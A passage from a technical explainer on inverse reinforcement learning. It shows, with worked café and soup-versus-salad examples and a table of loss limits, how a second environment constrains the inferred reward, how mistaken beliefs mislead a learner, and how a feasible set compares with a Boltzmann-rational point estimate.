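where V is the soft value of each state. With one environment, the learner can choose any V and obtain a reward that fits, which is the freedom that potential shaping allows. In a second environment, the demonstrator has a different policy and different values but the same reward, so the two versions of the right-hand side must be equal. This gives one equation for every state and action, with only two unknown values per state. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up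 to a constant added everywhere. Observing the same environment under two different discount rates can have the same effect.

With three or more actions, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so a wrong model will often produce equations that no reward can satisfy. A second environment therefore also tests the model. But a contradiction doesn't show which assumption is wrong, and some errors produce no contradiction.

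For example, the worker's colleague cares strongly whether the café is open. Counting the meal, finding it open is worth 6.5 to him and finding it shut is worth −16, a difference of 22.5. When the café extends its hours, the probability that it is open rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but suppose he believes it has risen only to 0.85. The value he places on going then rises by half as much as it should, so a learner that assumes his beliefs are correct infers a difference of 11.25.

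If his beliefs always move half as far from 0.8 as the true probability does, every new set of opening hours will confirm this wrong answer. If the café were really open 85% of the time, going there would be worth 3.1 to him, more than the canteen's 3, but the learner would put it at 2.6 and send him to the canteen. The error bound for active learning doesn't apply to him, because the reward that explains his behaviour everywhere isn't close to his true one.

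### One estimate and one set from the same data

Suppose soup is worth 0.4 more than salad to the worker. On 24 days out of 25, the salad is nearer the till, and she takes soup on only 40% of those days. On the other days, the two are equally close, and she takes soup 90% of the time.

She chooses soup on 42% of days overall, so a learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 infers that salad is better by log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Fitting a separate β to each kind of day doesn't help. The most probable explanation is still that she prefers salad, with β = 0 on the days when the two are equally close, because the other days far outnumber them.

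To build a feasible set, designers have to set a limit on how much reward she might be losing. Suppose they allow a loss of 0.30 a day when the salad is nearer and 0.06 when it isn't. Her true losses are 0.24 and 0.04, so both limits are correct. If one dish is better by x, her average daily loss is x times the share of days on which she takes the other.

| Data | Limit on loss | Possible advantage of soup |
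| --- | --- | --- |
| Salad nearer, soup on 40% of days | 0.30 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Equally close, soup on 90% of days | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| Both | Both | −0.07 to 0.50 |

The set contains the true value of 0.4, but it doesn't establish that she prefers soup. It is still enough to justify serving soup, because that can lose at most 0.07 a day, while serving salad could lose 0.50. A system that used the single estimate would serve salad and lose 0.4 a day. More days with the salad near the till would strengthen the case for salad under the Boltzmann-rational model, but they wouldn't change the set, because each kind of day contributes one constraint however often it occurs.

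The advantage comes from the designers' knowledge that she chooses well when the two lunches are equally close. If they had wrongly put the other limit at 0.20 instead of 0.30, the largest possible advantage of soup would have been 0.33, and the set would have excluded the truth. The data would not have revealed the mistake, because the set is never empty. A worker indifferent between soup and salad loses nothing whichever she eats, so indifference satisfies every limit.
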